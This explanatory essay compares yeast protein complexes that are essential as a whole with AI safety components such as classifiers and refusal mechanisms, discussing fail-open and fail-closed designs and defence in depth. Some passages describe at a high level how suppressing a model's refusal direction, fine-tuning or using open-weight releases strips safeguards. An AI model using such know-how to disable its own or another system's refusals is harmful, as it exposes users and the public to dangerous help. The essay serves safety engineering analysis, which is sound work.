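# Modular essentiality and AI safety: should safety components stand or fall together?

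## The question and the ideas it rests on

Many yeast proteins work in groups called complexes. In a pattern known as modular essentiality, the members of a given complex tend to be either mostly essential to the cell or mostly dispensable, so losing one member often has the same effect as losing the whole complex. AI systems also contain parts that work together, including the parts that prevent harm. Does losing one of these safety parts often have the same effect as losing all of them, and should engineers want it to?

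Suppose a company runs a chatbot with three protections against requests for help with building a weapon. A classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) screens each request, the chatbot's underlying model is trained to refuse such requests, and a second classifier screens each reply before the user sees it. Then the second classifier crashes. The other two protections might keep working, leaving replies unscreened. All three might fail because they depend on one another, while the chatbot keeps answering. Or the chatbot might stop until an engineer repairs the classifier, leaving users with honest questions unable to use it. The company's engineers have to decide which of these outcomes to design for.

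### Genes, complexes and a tea set

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for a protein. Researchers can test whether a cell needs a gene by deleting it and seeing whether the cell still grows. *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast* (Yeung, Sahin and Andrews, 2022) describes how a consortium of laboratories did this more than twenty years ago for each predicted gene in budding yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, the single-celled fungus used in baking and brewing. In each strain, the consortium replaced one gene with a marker for antibiotic resistance. About 1,000 genes turned out to be essential, and the yeast could live without any one of about 5,000 others.

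*Why are essential genes essential?* (Zhang and Ren, 2015) defines an essential gene as one that an organism or cell requires for survival. The definition doesn't specify conditions, but whether a gene is essential depends on them and on the host. *High throughput mutagenesis and screening for yeast engineering* describes how researchers tested the deletion strains in rich and minimal growth media, in high salt, and on a different sugar. A cell may need a gene in a minimal medium that it can survive without in a rich one.

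Single deletions also fail to reveal backups. About 80 per cent of the deletion strains grow almost as well as normal yeast, according to Yeung and colleagues, and part of the reason is redundancy, meaning that another component can do the work of the lost one. Researchers look for redundancy by disabling genes two at a time. A survey of roughly 18 million gene pairs found about 550,000 in which the double mutant grew worse than expected from the two single mutants, and some of those double mutants could not live at all. Removing one part and seeing no harm therefore does not show that the part does nothing.

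A protein complex is a set of proteins, called subunits, that bind to one another and work as a single unit. Because genes encode these subunits, biologists can use the deletion results to count how many subunits of each complex the cell cannot do without.

In *All or nothing* (2013), Ryan and colleagues suggest that essentiality is a property of the molecular machine more than of its individual parts, though they also report exceptions. The *Saccharomyces* Genome Database (SGD), a public reference on yeast genes, illustrates the paper's finding with a tea set in *Flip-Flopping Yeasts* (2013). To a grandmother who cannot live without her antique tea set, the pot, cups and saucers are all essential. To a teenager who cares only about video games, every piece is dispensable. Modular essentiality is the same pattern, with the subunits of a complex as the pieces and a cell as the owner. The analogy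 is imperfect because a tea set missing a saucer can still be used to serve tea, while only an experiment can show whether a complex missing a subunit still works.

### What counts as a safety function

Engineers had a vocabulary for safety long before language models existed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a safety-critical system, such as an aircraft or a nuclear reactor, as one whose failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. Its designers list the hazards and then add safeguards that make each harmful event less likely or less severe.

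A safety function is something a system does to prevent harm, such as refusing a dangerous request or stopping on command. One or more components carry out each function, and a component is any part that someone can remove or disable separately. The components that together carry out one function make up a module, and the larger system that the module serves is its host. A protein complex is a module whose host is the cell, and the components that produce a chatbot's refusals are a module whose host is the working chatbot.

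The two fields measure loss differently, which affects every comparison between them. The deletion project sorted genes by a yes-or-no test of whether the strain could live without them. Safety has no such test. The National Academies call it a common misconception that a system is either safe or unsafe. They define a system as safe when its risk, which combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is, stays below the level society tolerates. Losing a component may raise that risk slightly or enormously, so a claim that a safety function "failed as a whole" needs a measure and a threshold. For refusal, a common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully under a given attack.

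The components of a safety function lie at two levels, the model and the system. The model is the program that turns an input into an output. The system is the model plus whatever the developer puts around it, such as a chat interface and content filters. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat safeguards built into the model during development as a first line of defence and external safeguards on the running system as a second.

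### Components inside a model

Current language models are neural networks, which are made of many simple connected units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training repeatedly adjusts these weights using examples. Most language models also contain attention heads, small units within a layer that determine which earlier words affect how the model processes the current word. Neurons, heads and whole layers can all serve as components, since a researcher can switch any of them off.

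A direction is a less tangible kind of component. While a model processes text, the activity in a layer is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of many dimensions. Moving the point in one direction can correspond to changing a single concept. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) work with refusal directions, which help cause a model to refuse requests. Strengthening such a direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and suppressing it may lead the model to comply with harmful ones. A direction has no single location in the network, because many neurons contribute to it at once, but it still counts as a component because researchers can disable it and leave most of the model's other activity alone.

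None of these parts is labeled. In conventional engineering, each component has a written specification, but the National Academies point out that a learned component is specified by a set of training examples. Developers train a model to refuse, and the training determines which attention heads and directions produce the refusals. Yeast geneticists are in much the same position, since they have a working cell and no blueprint, but can disable one gene at a time.

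Ablation means disabling one part of a neural network to see what the model can no longer do. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares it to lesion studies in neuroscience, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong after it is damaged. Researchers can ablate a component by replacing its activity with zeros, with its average value, or with its activity on a different input.

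The method is easy to misread. Researchers often zero one attention head, measure performance again and take any drop as proof of the head's role. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) goes through the ways in which this misleads:

- One natural way of writing the code intervenes after the layer has already mixed the outputs of all its heads, so it does not isolate a single head at all.
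- A right-or-wrong score can hide real changes when the model is already near the bottom or the top of the scale.
- A drop means little unless it is larger than the drop from ablating comparable heads, on data that played no part in choosing the head.

With those precautions, five heads in the paper's own example still had an effect that replicated on new data, but the evidence that they served one particular task was weak.

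As in yeast, redundancy in transformers makes it hard to tell what a single component does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reports that attention heads are both specialised and massively redundant, and that researchers have removed most of a model's heads while keeping its performance acceptable. If ablating one head leaves refusal intact, the head may have had nothing to do with refusal, or another head may have compensated for its loss.

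### Components around a model

The components around a model are ordinary pieces of engineering with clear boundaries. Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points at which its classifiers can be applied: the user's input, the model's final output and, for agents (AI systems that act through software tools), the request an agent proposes to send to a tool and the content the tool returns. Other components monitor for problems over a longer period. Bengio and colleagues describe monitoring how people use a system, the model's internal activity and the reasoning it writes out before answering. They also list what an operator can do after a monitor raises an alarm, from logging the event to shutting the system down.

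An output classifier is a separable component because an operator can test it by itself, replace it with a better one, or switch it off without changing the model. It is much less clear whether anything inside a model is separable in this sense, and that has to be determined from the experiments.

Using several such layers together is called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it in its glossary as a strategy of multiple independent safeguards, so that others remain when one fails. Independence matters because two classifiers that share a blind spot, or run on the same server, can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

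### Who can change the components

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model on more data to suit it to a task or change its behavior. Developers use it to teach refusal, and further fine-tuning can undo that training. In this report, tampering means any change to a model's weights or internal activity after release that weakens its safety, whether intended or not.

How easily an outsider can tamper with a model depends on where its weights are. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers and users only send requests, though some providers also let customers fine-tune the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or alter it on their own computers. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, and add that a release is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

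This affects where developers should put a safety function. Someone who downloads a model's weights does not have to run the developer's classifiers. Only the protections inside the weights are certain to come with the model, and researchers understand the structure of those protections least. A company can enforce a rule that the system must halt when its output classifier fails if the model runs on the company's own servers, but not if it runs on someone else's computer.

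### Failing open and failing closed

When a safety component fails, a fail-open system keeps running without its protection, while a fail-closed system stays protected by refusing, stopping, or relying on another component.

The content filter in Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that hosts OpenAI's models, is an example of failing open. It uses classifiers to check both the user's prompt and the model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The reply arrives with the usual success code and includes an error message saying that the filter did not run.

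The same page advises developers to check for that message. An application that does so and withholds any unfiltered reply fails closed, even though its filter fails open. The answer can therefore depend on whether one is describing the filter or the whole application. The outage also doesn't affect the model's own training to refuse, so a system without its filter may still have some protection.

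Coalson and Hong apply the terms "fail-open" and "fail-closed" to the inside of a model. They observe that traditional safety mechanisms often respond to a partial failure by denying the request, whereas the usual training of language models doesn't constrain how refusal is arranged internally. They call refusal fail-open when suppressing one direction is enough to produce unsafe answers. It would be fail-closed if other, independent mechanisms still produced refusals. In their usage, failing closed means having a working backup, while in a power plant or a payment system it more often means that the machine stops. The difference matters a great deal to the user, because the service continues only if there is a backup.

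### How safety functions behave, and how to build them

The question about AI systems has two parts. The first is how safety functions behave. If a researcher disables one component of a model's refusal, does the rest keep working or does refusal collapse? Experiments can answer that, at least for particular models under particular attacks. The second is how engineers should build safety functions, which depends partly on experimental results but also on who might tamper with the system, how serious an outage would be and how much risk people will tolerate.

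Knowing how safety functions behave does not settle how to build them. Suppose refusal in current models does collapse when one component is lost. One engineer may see this as a fault and train in backups. Another may accept the collapse and try to tie refusal to the model's abilities, so that removing it leaves a model not worth using. Their designs differ because they disagree about which threat matters most.

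Evidence from yeast cannot settle whether safety components should stand or fall together, because yeast's protein complexes evolved and nobody designed them to withstand sabotage. A cell that dies because it lacks one subunit has failed, but a chatbot that stops responding when a classifier is missing may be doing what its operator intended.

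## Protein complexes that are essential as a whole

By 2002 biologists had a large catalogue of budding yeast's essential genes, from the deletion project, and another of which proteins bind together. Dezső, Oltvai and Barabási (2003) compared the two in *Bioinformatics Analysis of Experimentally Determined Protein Complexes in the Yeast Saccharomyces cerevisiae* and found that the essential proteins were concentrated in particular complexes.

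To catalogue the complexes, researchers attached a tag to one protein, pulled it out of the cell with whatever was stuck to it, and identified the proteins with a mass spectrometer. This method picks up proteins that don't belong to the complex as well as true subunits. To tell them apart, Dezső and colleagues looked at when the cell makes each protein. They treated proteins whose genes are active at the same times as those of the rest of the complex as its core, and called the others a "halo". In three large complexes, 38 of the 40 core proteins were essential, while in three others, only one of 49 was. The halo proteins showed no such uniformity.

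They then labeled 383 complexes as essential if at least 60 per cent of the core proteins were essential, and non-essential if at least 60 per cent were not. That gave 174 essential complexes, 155 non-essential ones and 54 that fitted neither label. When they filled the same complexes with proteins drawn at random from the whole cell, only nine were essential.

Dezső and colleagues proposed that each core protein does something in the complex that no other protein can do, so removing any one of them stops the complex from working. All the core proteins are then essential if the cell needs the complex, and none is if the cell can survive without it. But finding no essential subunits doesn't show that the complex needs every subunit to work. Losing a subunit might break a complex that the cell can survive without, or the complex might work well without that subunit. Deleting genes one at a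 time cannot distinguish these cases.

### Comparing the pattern with chance

One of the 2003 analysis's two weaknesses is that it treated every catch as a separate complex, as Hart, Lee and Marcotte (2007) pointed out in *A high-accuracy consensus map of yeast protein complexes reveals modular nature*. Four of its "complexes" were catches from the nuclear pore (the large channel through which molecules enter and leave the nucleus), so the count of 174 includes repeats.

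The random comparison was also too weak a baseline. About 17 per cent of all yeast proteins are essential, but at least 37 per cent of the proteins in these complexes are, so random complexes drawn from the whole cell would contain few essential proteins however they were grouped. The gap between 174 and nine therefore reflects both modular essentiality, which is the concentration of essential proteins in some complexes rather than others, and the higher share of essential proteins in complexes overall.

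Hart and colleagues dealt with both problems. They merged three large sets of fishing data, scored each pair of proteins by how much more often the two turned up together than chance would predict, and grouped the high-scoring pairs into 390 complexes containing 1,689 proteins, 602 of them essential. Then they kept the complexes unchanged and randomly reassigned the 602 "essential" labels among the 1,689 proteins, repeating this 10,000 times.

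Reshuffling the labels is the right comparison because small complexes often look uniform by chance. With 36 per cent of the proteins essential, a complex of two has about a 54 per cent chance of being all one kind if the labels are assigned at random, so a list of uniform pairs would be weak evidence. A complex of eight would be wholly essential by chance only about once in 4,000 times, yet all eight subunits of the exocyst, which helps deliver cargo to the cell's outer membrane, are essential. Reshuffling accounts for complexes of every size at once. It also holds the total number of essential proteins fixed, so the only thing that changes is which proteins share a complex.

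As the idea predicts, more of the real complexes than the shuffled ones had over 70 per cent essential subunits, more had under 10 per cent, and fewer fell in between. In the 64 complexes above 70 per cent, 330 of 379 proteins (87 per cent) were essential. That figure is high partly because Hart and colleagues chose complexes above that threshold. It is more telling that these 64 complexes accounted for 32 per cent of all essential genes in yeast.

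If anything, errors in the map probably hide some of the pattern. The grouping method puts each protein in exactly one complex, so it can merge complexes that share subunits. SAGA and TFIID, which both help switch genes on, share five proteins, and the method grouped them into a single cluster. The cluster looks mixed because it combines TFIID, which is essential, with SAGA, which is not.

### How often the rule holds exactly

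The slogan "all or nothing" is too strong. In *All or nothing*, Ryan and colleagues repeated Hart's comparison on a list of complexes that curators had compiled by hand from small, careful experiments. They found the same surplus at both ends of the scale, but only 105 of the 401 complexes (26 per cent) consisted purely of essential or purely of non-essential subunits.

Purity is a strict standard, since a complex of 20 subunits fails it with a single exception. Even so, 26 per cent is surprisingly low if the list contains many two-subunit complexes, more than half of which should be pure by chance. The paper does not say how many complexes would be pure by chance. It seems safer to judge the strength of the pattern by the comparison with shuffled labels, and to conclude from the 105 only that exceptions are common.

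Ryan and colleagues wanted to know why the exceptions exist. If a complex works as one unit, why can a cell survive without some subunits of a vital complex, and why does it die without one subunit of a complex that it can otherwise do without? Answering the first question requires a way to detect backups, and geneticists use double mutants for this.

### Measuring what two losses do together

Fitness here means growth compared with normal yeast, so that 1 is normal and 0 is dead. When two genes have nothing to do with each other, geneticists expect the effects of losing them to multiply. A strain that grows at 0.9 without gene A and at 0.8 without gene B should grow at 0.72 without both. A genetic interaction, as *TheCellMap.org*, a guide to a database of yeast interactions, defines it, is the departure from that expectation:

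interaction = *f*(AB) − *f*(A) × *f*(B)

Here *f*(A) and *f*(B) are the fitnesses of the single mutants, and *f*(AB) is the fitness of the double mutant. Some invented numbers show how the sign works.

Suppose A and B can each hold the same piece of a vital complex in place. A cell without A has a fitness of 0.95, because B still holds the piece, and a cell without B also has a fitness of 0.95. The expected fitness of a cell without either is about 0.90. But the complex falls apart and the cell dies, so its fitness is 0 and the interaction is 0 − 0.90 = −0.90. A strongly negative interaction is a sign of redundancy.

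Now suppose C and D belong to a complex that helps growth but isn't vital, and that the complex stops working if either is missing. A cell without C grows at 0.7, and so does a cell without D. The expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. But removing D from a cell that already lacks C changes nothing, because the complex has already stopped working. The double mutant still grows at 0.7, so the interaction is 0.7 − 0.49 = +0.21. A positive value suggests that the two parts depend on each other, or at least that they work in the same chain.

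Comparing single and double deletions separates the two kinds of harmless deletion that looked identical before. Positive interactions among the subunits of a dispensable complex suggest that the complex fails as a unit and that the cell tolerates the loss. The same comparison works for any parts that a researcher can disable one at a time and in pairs, including parts of a neural network.

However, the formula cannot reveal backups when one of the two genes is essential. If gene A is essential, *f*(A) is zero, so the expected fitness of the double mutant is also zero, and losing a second gene cannot lower it further. To look for backups inside an essential complex, researchers must either test its non-essential subunits or use weakened versions of the essential genes.

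In *Functional Maps of Protein Complexes from Quantitative Genetic Interaction Data*, Bandyopadhyay, Kelley and colleagues (2008) applied this reasoning to 743 genes involved in maintaining yeast chromosomes, with measurements for about 183,000 gene pairs. By combining the interactions with data on which proteins bind, they found 91 modules. Interactions were mostly positive in 19 of these and mostly negative in nine, while the rest showed no clear tendency. The positive modules were unsurprising, because if losing either of two subunits stops a complex from working, losing both should be no worse.

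The negative modules were more puzzling, and Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suspected that they were the essential ones. Among complexes already known from small experiments, 80 per cent of those with mainly negative interactions contained at least one essential gene, compared with 20 per cent of those with mainly positive interactions. The modules they found themselves showed the same pattern, at 55 and 21 per cent, but those figures represent only about five of nine modules and four of 19.

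So the backups turn up in essential complexes. The test includes only nonessential subunits, and in a complex that the cell needs, such a subunit must either do little or have a backup. When a second deletion removes the backup, the cell sickens or dies.

### Backups inside a complex

*All or nothing* made the same argument with a cleaner test, using only pairs in which both genes were non-essential. Ryan and colleagues called a complex essential if at least 60 per cent of its subunits were essential, and non-essential if fewer than 40 per cent were. In essential complexes, 22 of the 53 measured pairs (42 per cent) had a strong negative interaction, compared with 84 of 1,819 (5 per cent) in non-essential complexes. The first group is small because essential complexes have few non-essential subunits, but chance is a very poor explanation for such a large gap.

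A subunit needs only one partner to back it up, so we shouldn't expect every pair in an essential complex to have a negative interaction. About 65 per cent of the genes in the analysis had a negative interaction with at least one other member of their complex. The 5 per cent figure for non-essential complexes is probably too low, because some backups matter only under a drug or other stress that the experiment did not apply.

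Gene duplication explained none of the 22 redundant pairs. It is the obvious source of a backup, because the two copies of a gene, called paralogs, may go on doing similar work. Among 315 negative interactions that other studies had reported between members of the same complex, duplication could account for 67, and 50 of those were in the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins. So outside the ribosome, most subunits that can stand in for each other are not related by descent. How they do so is still unclear. Perhaps two quite different proteins each help to hold a structure together, and the structure survives the loss of either.

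### Proteins with a second job

A different explanation covers the essential protein in an otherwise dispensable complex. The protein may also serve somewhere else. Biologists call this moonlighting.

Ryan and colleagues found 49 essential genes in non-essential complexes, excluding the ribosome. Of these, 23 (47 per cent) encoded proteins that belonged to more than one complex, compared with 85 (15 per cent) of the 564 non-essential genes in the same complexes. Proteins from the two groups were about equally likely to belong to another non-essential complex, so extra membership alone doesn't make a protein essential. But 14 of the 49 essential genes encoded proteins that also belonged to an essential complex, compared with five of the 564 non-essential genes.

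Sdh3 is an apparent exception to the rule. It is the only essential protein in succinate dehydrogenase, a complex that helps supply the cell's energy. But researchers later found that Sdh3 also belongs to TIM22, a complex the cell needs, which inserts proteins into a membrane of the mitochondrion, the compartment where the cell gets much of its energy. Deleting the gene for Sdh3 removes a part from both complexes, and the cell dies because of the damage to TIM22.

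That leaves 26 of the 49 without a known second complex. *All or nothing* suggests that many of them have unrecorded second roles, as Sdh3 once did. Essential genes in non-essential complexes affect the cell's sensitivity to more drugs than their neighbors do (a median of 33 versus 27), and databases link them to more biological processes. This is reasonable but indirect evidence for second roles, because these proteins could matter more for some other reason.

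### Complexes that change status together

If the complex is the unit that matters, its subunits should gain or lose importance together when circumstances change. One way to check is to compare budding yeast with fission yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces pombe*. The two species diverged at least 400 million years ago, and researchers have tested almost all the genes of both by deletion.

*All or nothing* compared the two species and found modular essentiality in fission yeast as well, across 104 complexes with experimental support. Most genes with a single counterpart in the other species had the same status in both, but 17 per cent were essential in one yeast and dispensable in the other. These genes were concentrated in certain complexes. In 14 complexes, at least 80 per cent of the subunits had switched status, while in 64 per cent of complexes none had.

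| Complex | Subunits | Essential in fission yeast | Essential in budding yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitochondrial ribosome, large part | 40 | 36 | 2 |
| Mitochondrial ribosome, small part | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| Golgi proton pump | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| DASH, which helps separate chromosomes | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| TOR complex 2, a signaling complex | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The mitochondrial ribosome is the best understood case. It builds the proteins encoded by the small amount of DNA in mitochondria. Budding yeast can survive without this DNA, so it can also survive without the ribosome. Fission yeast needs both, so nearly every protein in the ribosome is essential in that species.

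Budding yeast and fission yeast have been separated for so long that they differ in many ways, so Ryan and colleagues also looked at a third species, *Candida albicans*. It is more closely related to budding yeast, but like fission yeast it cannot live without its mitochondrial DNA. Only some of its genes had been tested, but all the tested members of the large subunit of its mitochondrial ribosome were essential. Dependence on mitochondrial DNA therefore predicted the result better than ancestry did. Known biological differences between budding and fission yeast could explain seven of the 14 switches, but the other seven still lack such an explanation.

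### Function or position in the network

The switches are also relevant to an older dispute about why proteins with many binding partners, called hubs, are more likely to be essential than proteins with few. An early explanation was that hubs hold the cell's whole network of interactions together. In *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, He and Zhang (2006) proposed a simpler explanation, that about 3 per cent of the interactions in yeast are themselves indispensable and a protein with many interactions is more likely to take part in one of them.

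*Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential* (Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues, 2008) tested both ideas on six maps of yeast interactions. If essential proteins held the network together, removing them should break it up more than removing other proteins with equally many partners, but it didn't. In one map, the largest connected piece contained 52 per cent of the proteins after the essential ones were removed, and about 50 per cent after matching non-essential ones were removed.

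Two proteins that share several partners tend to be either both essential or both nonessential, even when they do not bind each other. This conflicts with He and Zhang's idea, which implies that whether one such protein is essential should be independent of whether the other is. In the same map, 1,135 of 1,849 such pairs matched, while the model predicted fewer than 950.

Zotenko and colleagues concluded that hubs are essential mainly because many of them belong to large, tightly connected modules that do work the cell needs. Depending on the map, 74 to 81 per cent of proteins in these modules were essential, against 6 to 12 per cent in other tightly connected modules. Only 13 to 35 per cent of hubs outside the essential modules were essential. This evidence is partly circular, because the method selected modules for being rich in essential proteins. To account for this, the researchers reassigned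 the essential labels at random 100,000 times, keeping the number of partners the same, and repeated the selection each time. The contrast between hubs inside and outside the modules was consistently weaker with the random labels.

The switches between species support the same conclusion. Proteins in a complex tend to keep the same partners over long periods of evolution, so a subunit can go from essential to dispensable with hardly any change to its place in the network, because the cell no longer needs the complex's function.

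Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, found that within a complex containing essential proteins, the essential subunits have more partners inside the complex than the non-essential ones do. They suggest that the well-connected subunits may do more to maintain the complex's structure or function. The need for the complex as a whole seems to explain why so many of its subunits are essential, and the number of partners each subunit has within the complex may help explain why some are not.

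### Making an essential part dispensable

A lethal deletion shows that a cell with its present genes cannot survive the loss. A further mutation that lets the cell survive is called a bypass suppressor. This is an extreme positive interaction under the formula. For example, if *f*(A) is zero and the double mutant grows at 0.6, the interaction is +0.6.

van Leeuwen, Pons and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic analysis of bypass suppression of essential genes*, looked for such mutations on a large scale in budding yeast. They built strains in which an essential gene was missing from the chromosome and a heat-sensitive version, carried on a removable piece of DNA, kept the cells alive. They grew 100 to 150 million cells of each strain near the temperature at which the spare version fails, so that cells with a helpful new mutation would outgrow the rest. Then they selected for cells that had lost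 the spare gene altogether. Any survivors were living without a gene that yeast supposedly cannot live without.

Of 728 essential genes, 124 (17 per cent) were dispensable in this way. This is a minimum, because the method relies on spontaneous mutations and could miss rare ones. Genes that encode members of protein complexes were less likely than other essential genes to be among the 124.

Of the 149 complexes with at least two tested essential subunits, 105 had no tested subunit that the cell could adapt to survive without. These included the proteasome, which breaks down unwanted proteins, and other basic machinery. In 11 complexes, the cell could adapt to the loss of any one of the tested subunits, and in eight it could adapt to the loss of some but not others. Van Leeuwen and colleagues left the other 25 unclassified because they could bypass only one subunit or because the subunits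 they could bypass also belonged to other complexes.

The 105 complexes with no bypassable subunit are weaker evidence than they seem. Because 83 per cent of the tested genes resisted bypass, a complex with two tested subunits would have about a 69 per cent chance of containing no bypassable one even if the subunits were independent. The observed share was 70 per cent. Larger complexes are better evidence, because ten independent subunits would all resist bypass only about 15 per cent of the time. The 11 uniformly bypassable complexes are also hard to attribute to chance, since independent results would produce about four at most.

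TOR complex 2 shows how a whole complex can become dispensable at once. It starts a chain of signals that leads the cell to make sphingolipids, a class of fats. Mutations further along the chain can restart production without TOR complex 2, and the cell then no longer needs any of the complex's parts. It is also one of the complexes that fission yeast does without.

The mixed complexes suggest that a module can have a structural core that must be complete and other parts that the cell can replace. In the nuclear pore, the cell could manage without some of the proteins that line the channel and control what passes through, but not without most of the proteins that form the structure. In RSC, a complex that rearranges the packaging of DNA, two regulatory subunits became dispensable after small changes to the catalytic subunit, but the structural subunits remained essential.

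The 105 complexes were not compared with chance, but complexes in fission yeast have been. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic analysis reveals the prevalence and principles of bypassable gene essentiality*, tested 142 essential genes on one arm of a chromosome and found ways to bypass 38 of them, or 27 per cent. They caused mutations with a chemical and with mobile pieces of DNA, and also made cells overproduce other proteins, so their rate is not directly comparable with the 17 per cent in budding yeast. The subunits of a complex tended to be either all bypassable or all not, though four complexes were mixed. The complexes were more uniform than when the researchers shuffled the results among the genes 1,000 times.

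Li and colleagues also used the pattern to make predictions. In three cases, they took a complex with one subunit known to be bypassable, tested the other subunits, and found that they were bypassable too.

The bypass results closely match the differences in essentiality between species. Among genes with a single counterpart in budding yeast, 24 of the 31 bypassable ones were non-essential there, compared with 13 of the 93 that resisted bypass. All seven tested genes for mitochondrial protein production were bypassable, and the same 12 suppressors worked for each. Those suppressors also let fission yeast live without its mitochondrial DNA. A change to one gene could therefore make the whole group non-essential, reproducing a difference between two species that diverged hundreds of millions of years ago.

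Fission yeast has two related complexes built around the protein Clr6, and only one of them is essential. Li and colleagues found that the cell could survive the loss of several subunits from the essential complex if it also lost a particular subunit of the other. The first complex seems to be essential at least partly because it restrains the second, so the cell needs it less when the second is disrupted.

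### Evidence from animals and human cells

Evidence from species other than yeast is more limited. *All or nothing* reports that essential genes also cluster in complexes in mice, though less strongly than in yeast. This was an early analysis that covered only the genes that researchers had deleted in mice by then.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues compared their yeast results with deletion data from 739 human cell lines. The human counterparts of bypassable yeast genes were often essential in some lines and not in others. As in yeast, human genes that were essential in only some lines were less likely to belong to protein complexes, especially large ones.

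In *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*, Billmann and colleagues (2026) measured interactions directly by disabling about four million pairs of genes in a human cell line called HAP1. They found roughly 89,000 interactions. Genes with similar interactions fell into modules that matched protein complexes and pathways, much as they do in yeast. In *Conserved principles of genetic networks revealed through global mapping of genetic interactions*, Andrews (2026) reports that the network includes thousands of extreme cases, both pairs whose joint loss is lethal and pairs in which one loss offsets another. This is good evidence that modules organize the effects of gene loss in human cells, but it is a different measurement from Hart's and does not by itself give the share of human complexes that are essential as a whole.

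Human cells also have backups inside modules. *Functional modules predict cancer-relevant genetic interactions in mammalian cells* (2025) started from groups of genes that tend to be essential in the same cell lines, and tested pairs within selected groups. Genetic interactions were five to 16 times as common among these pairs as among random ones. One of the most consistent was between STT3A and STT3B, two related proteins that attach sugar chains to other proteins. Several kinds of cells could do without either one, but not both.

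## What "essential together" could mean in an AI system

When deleting the gene for one subunit kills a yeast cell, it is usually because the complex stops working without that subunit and the cell cannot live without the complex. Yeast researchers can often treat these two dependencies as one, since a dead strain is evidence of both. In an AI system, the first can easily exist without the second, because a chatbot can lose its refusals and still write code and answer questions.

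Applied to a safety function, "essential together" could mean at least four things:

- Joint necessity: if any one component is missing, the safety function fails.
- Obligate dependence: no component gives any protection without the others.
- Host dependence: the host cannot do its ordinary work without the safety function.
- Enforced halting: someone has arranged for the host to stop when the safety function fails, although it could otherwise carry on.

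Joint necessity and obligate dependence sound alike, so it helps to write them down exactly. Let S(X) be the level of protection when only the components in the set X are working, measured for example by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Let M be the full set of components, and let t be the lowest level of protection that counts as adequate. Joint necessity then means

S(M) ≥ t, and S(M without *i*) < t for every component *i*

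while obligate dependence means

S(only *i*) = S(none) for every component *i*.

In a module of two components, removing one leaves only the other, so both definitions concern the same damaged system. Joint necessity requires only that the remaining protection be inadequate, whereas obligate dependence requires that there be none.

### Proteins that cannot work apart

The word "obligate" comes from biology. Nooren and Thornton (2003), in *Diversity of protein–protein interactions*, call a protein complex obligate if its subunits do not exist as stable structures on their own inside the cell. The subunits usually cannot perform the complex's function alone either. The Arc repressor, for example, consists of two identical proteins that bind DNA only as a pair. *On the binding affinity of macromolecular interactions* adds that separating the subunits of an obligate complex irreversibly destroys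 its structure and function. In a non-obligate complex, the subunits can exist independently, as an antibody and its target do before they bind.

Finding two components always together is poor evidence that either needs the other. Thrombin, an enzyme, and rodniin, a protein that blocks it, are each stable alone but hardly ever separate once they bind. A single complex can also contain both permanent and temporary bonds. In G proteins, which relay signals inside cells, the beta and gamma subunits stay together permanently while the alpha subunit joins and leaves, as *DynaFace* describes. Nooren and Thornton conclude that obligate and non-obligate complexes lie on a continuum, and that some proteins may stick together for no functional reason.

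An obligate module, in the sense that matters for safety, works only when complete (joint necessity), and its components do nothing useful alone (obligate dependence). An output classifier is not part of such a module, since it can screen replies whether or not an input classifier is running. The case is less clear inside a model. An attention head does nothing outside its network, because it needs earlier layers to supply its input and later layers to use its output. Every internal component is obligate in that sense, so the sense is too broad to be useful. A more useful test is to leave the rest of the network in place, disable all the refusal components but one, and see whether the model still refuses anything.

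### Locks, alarms, elevators and seat belts

Each of the four relations can hold without the other three, and ordinary objects show this more easily than neural networks do.

Suppose a bank fits a safe with two locks and gives each key to a different employee, so that neither can open it alone. If either lock breaks, one employee can open the safe without the other, so the two locks are jointly necessary for this protection. But the remaining lock still keeps out everyone who has no key, so the locks are not obligate. The safe can also still store money, and no device prevents the bank from using it.

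A smoke alarm and its battery come closer to an obligate module, since neither can detect smoke without the other. But the house is just as comfortable with a dead alarm, so the occupants may not notice it. According to the National Fire Protection Association's report *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, battery-powered alarms operated in 81 per cent of fires large enough to trigger them, compared with 94 per cent for alarms wired to the mains. Power problems, such as missing or dead batteries, were the most common reason for failure.

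Components can have obligate dependence without joint necessity. An example is a set of three smoke detectors wired so that the siren sounds only when at least two detect smoke. No detector can raise the alarm alone, but the system still works after losing any one of them.

An elevator that hangs from four cables is an example of host dependence. The cables both lift the car and keep it from falling, so nobody can remove this protection and still have a working elevator. But no single cable is necessary, because each is strong enough to carry the full car alone.

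American cars of the 1974 model year are a well-documented example of enforced halting. Drivers had been defeating seat belt reminders by tucking a fastened belt behind the seat or tying a knot in it. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), the government then required an interlock that let a car start only if the driver was seated and the belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches. The engine could run without the belts, and the driver's belt worked whether or not the passenger wore one, so only the added interlock kept the car from starting.

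If someone has added a dependence to a system, someone else can remove it. The cars had a bypass button, and The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a public backlash against the requirement. Congress passed a law against it on October 27, 1974, and a letter from NHTSA, the federal agency that regulates car safety, dates the end of the requirement to two days later. Neither a button nor a law could remove the elevator's dependence on its cables.

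### What happens after the loss

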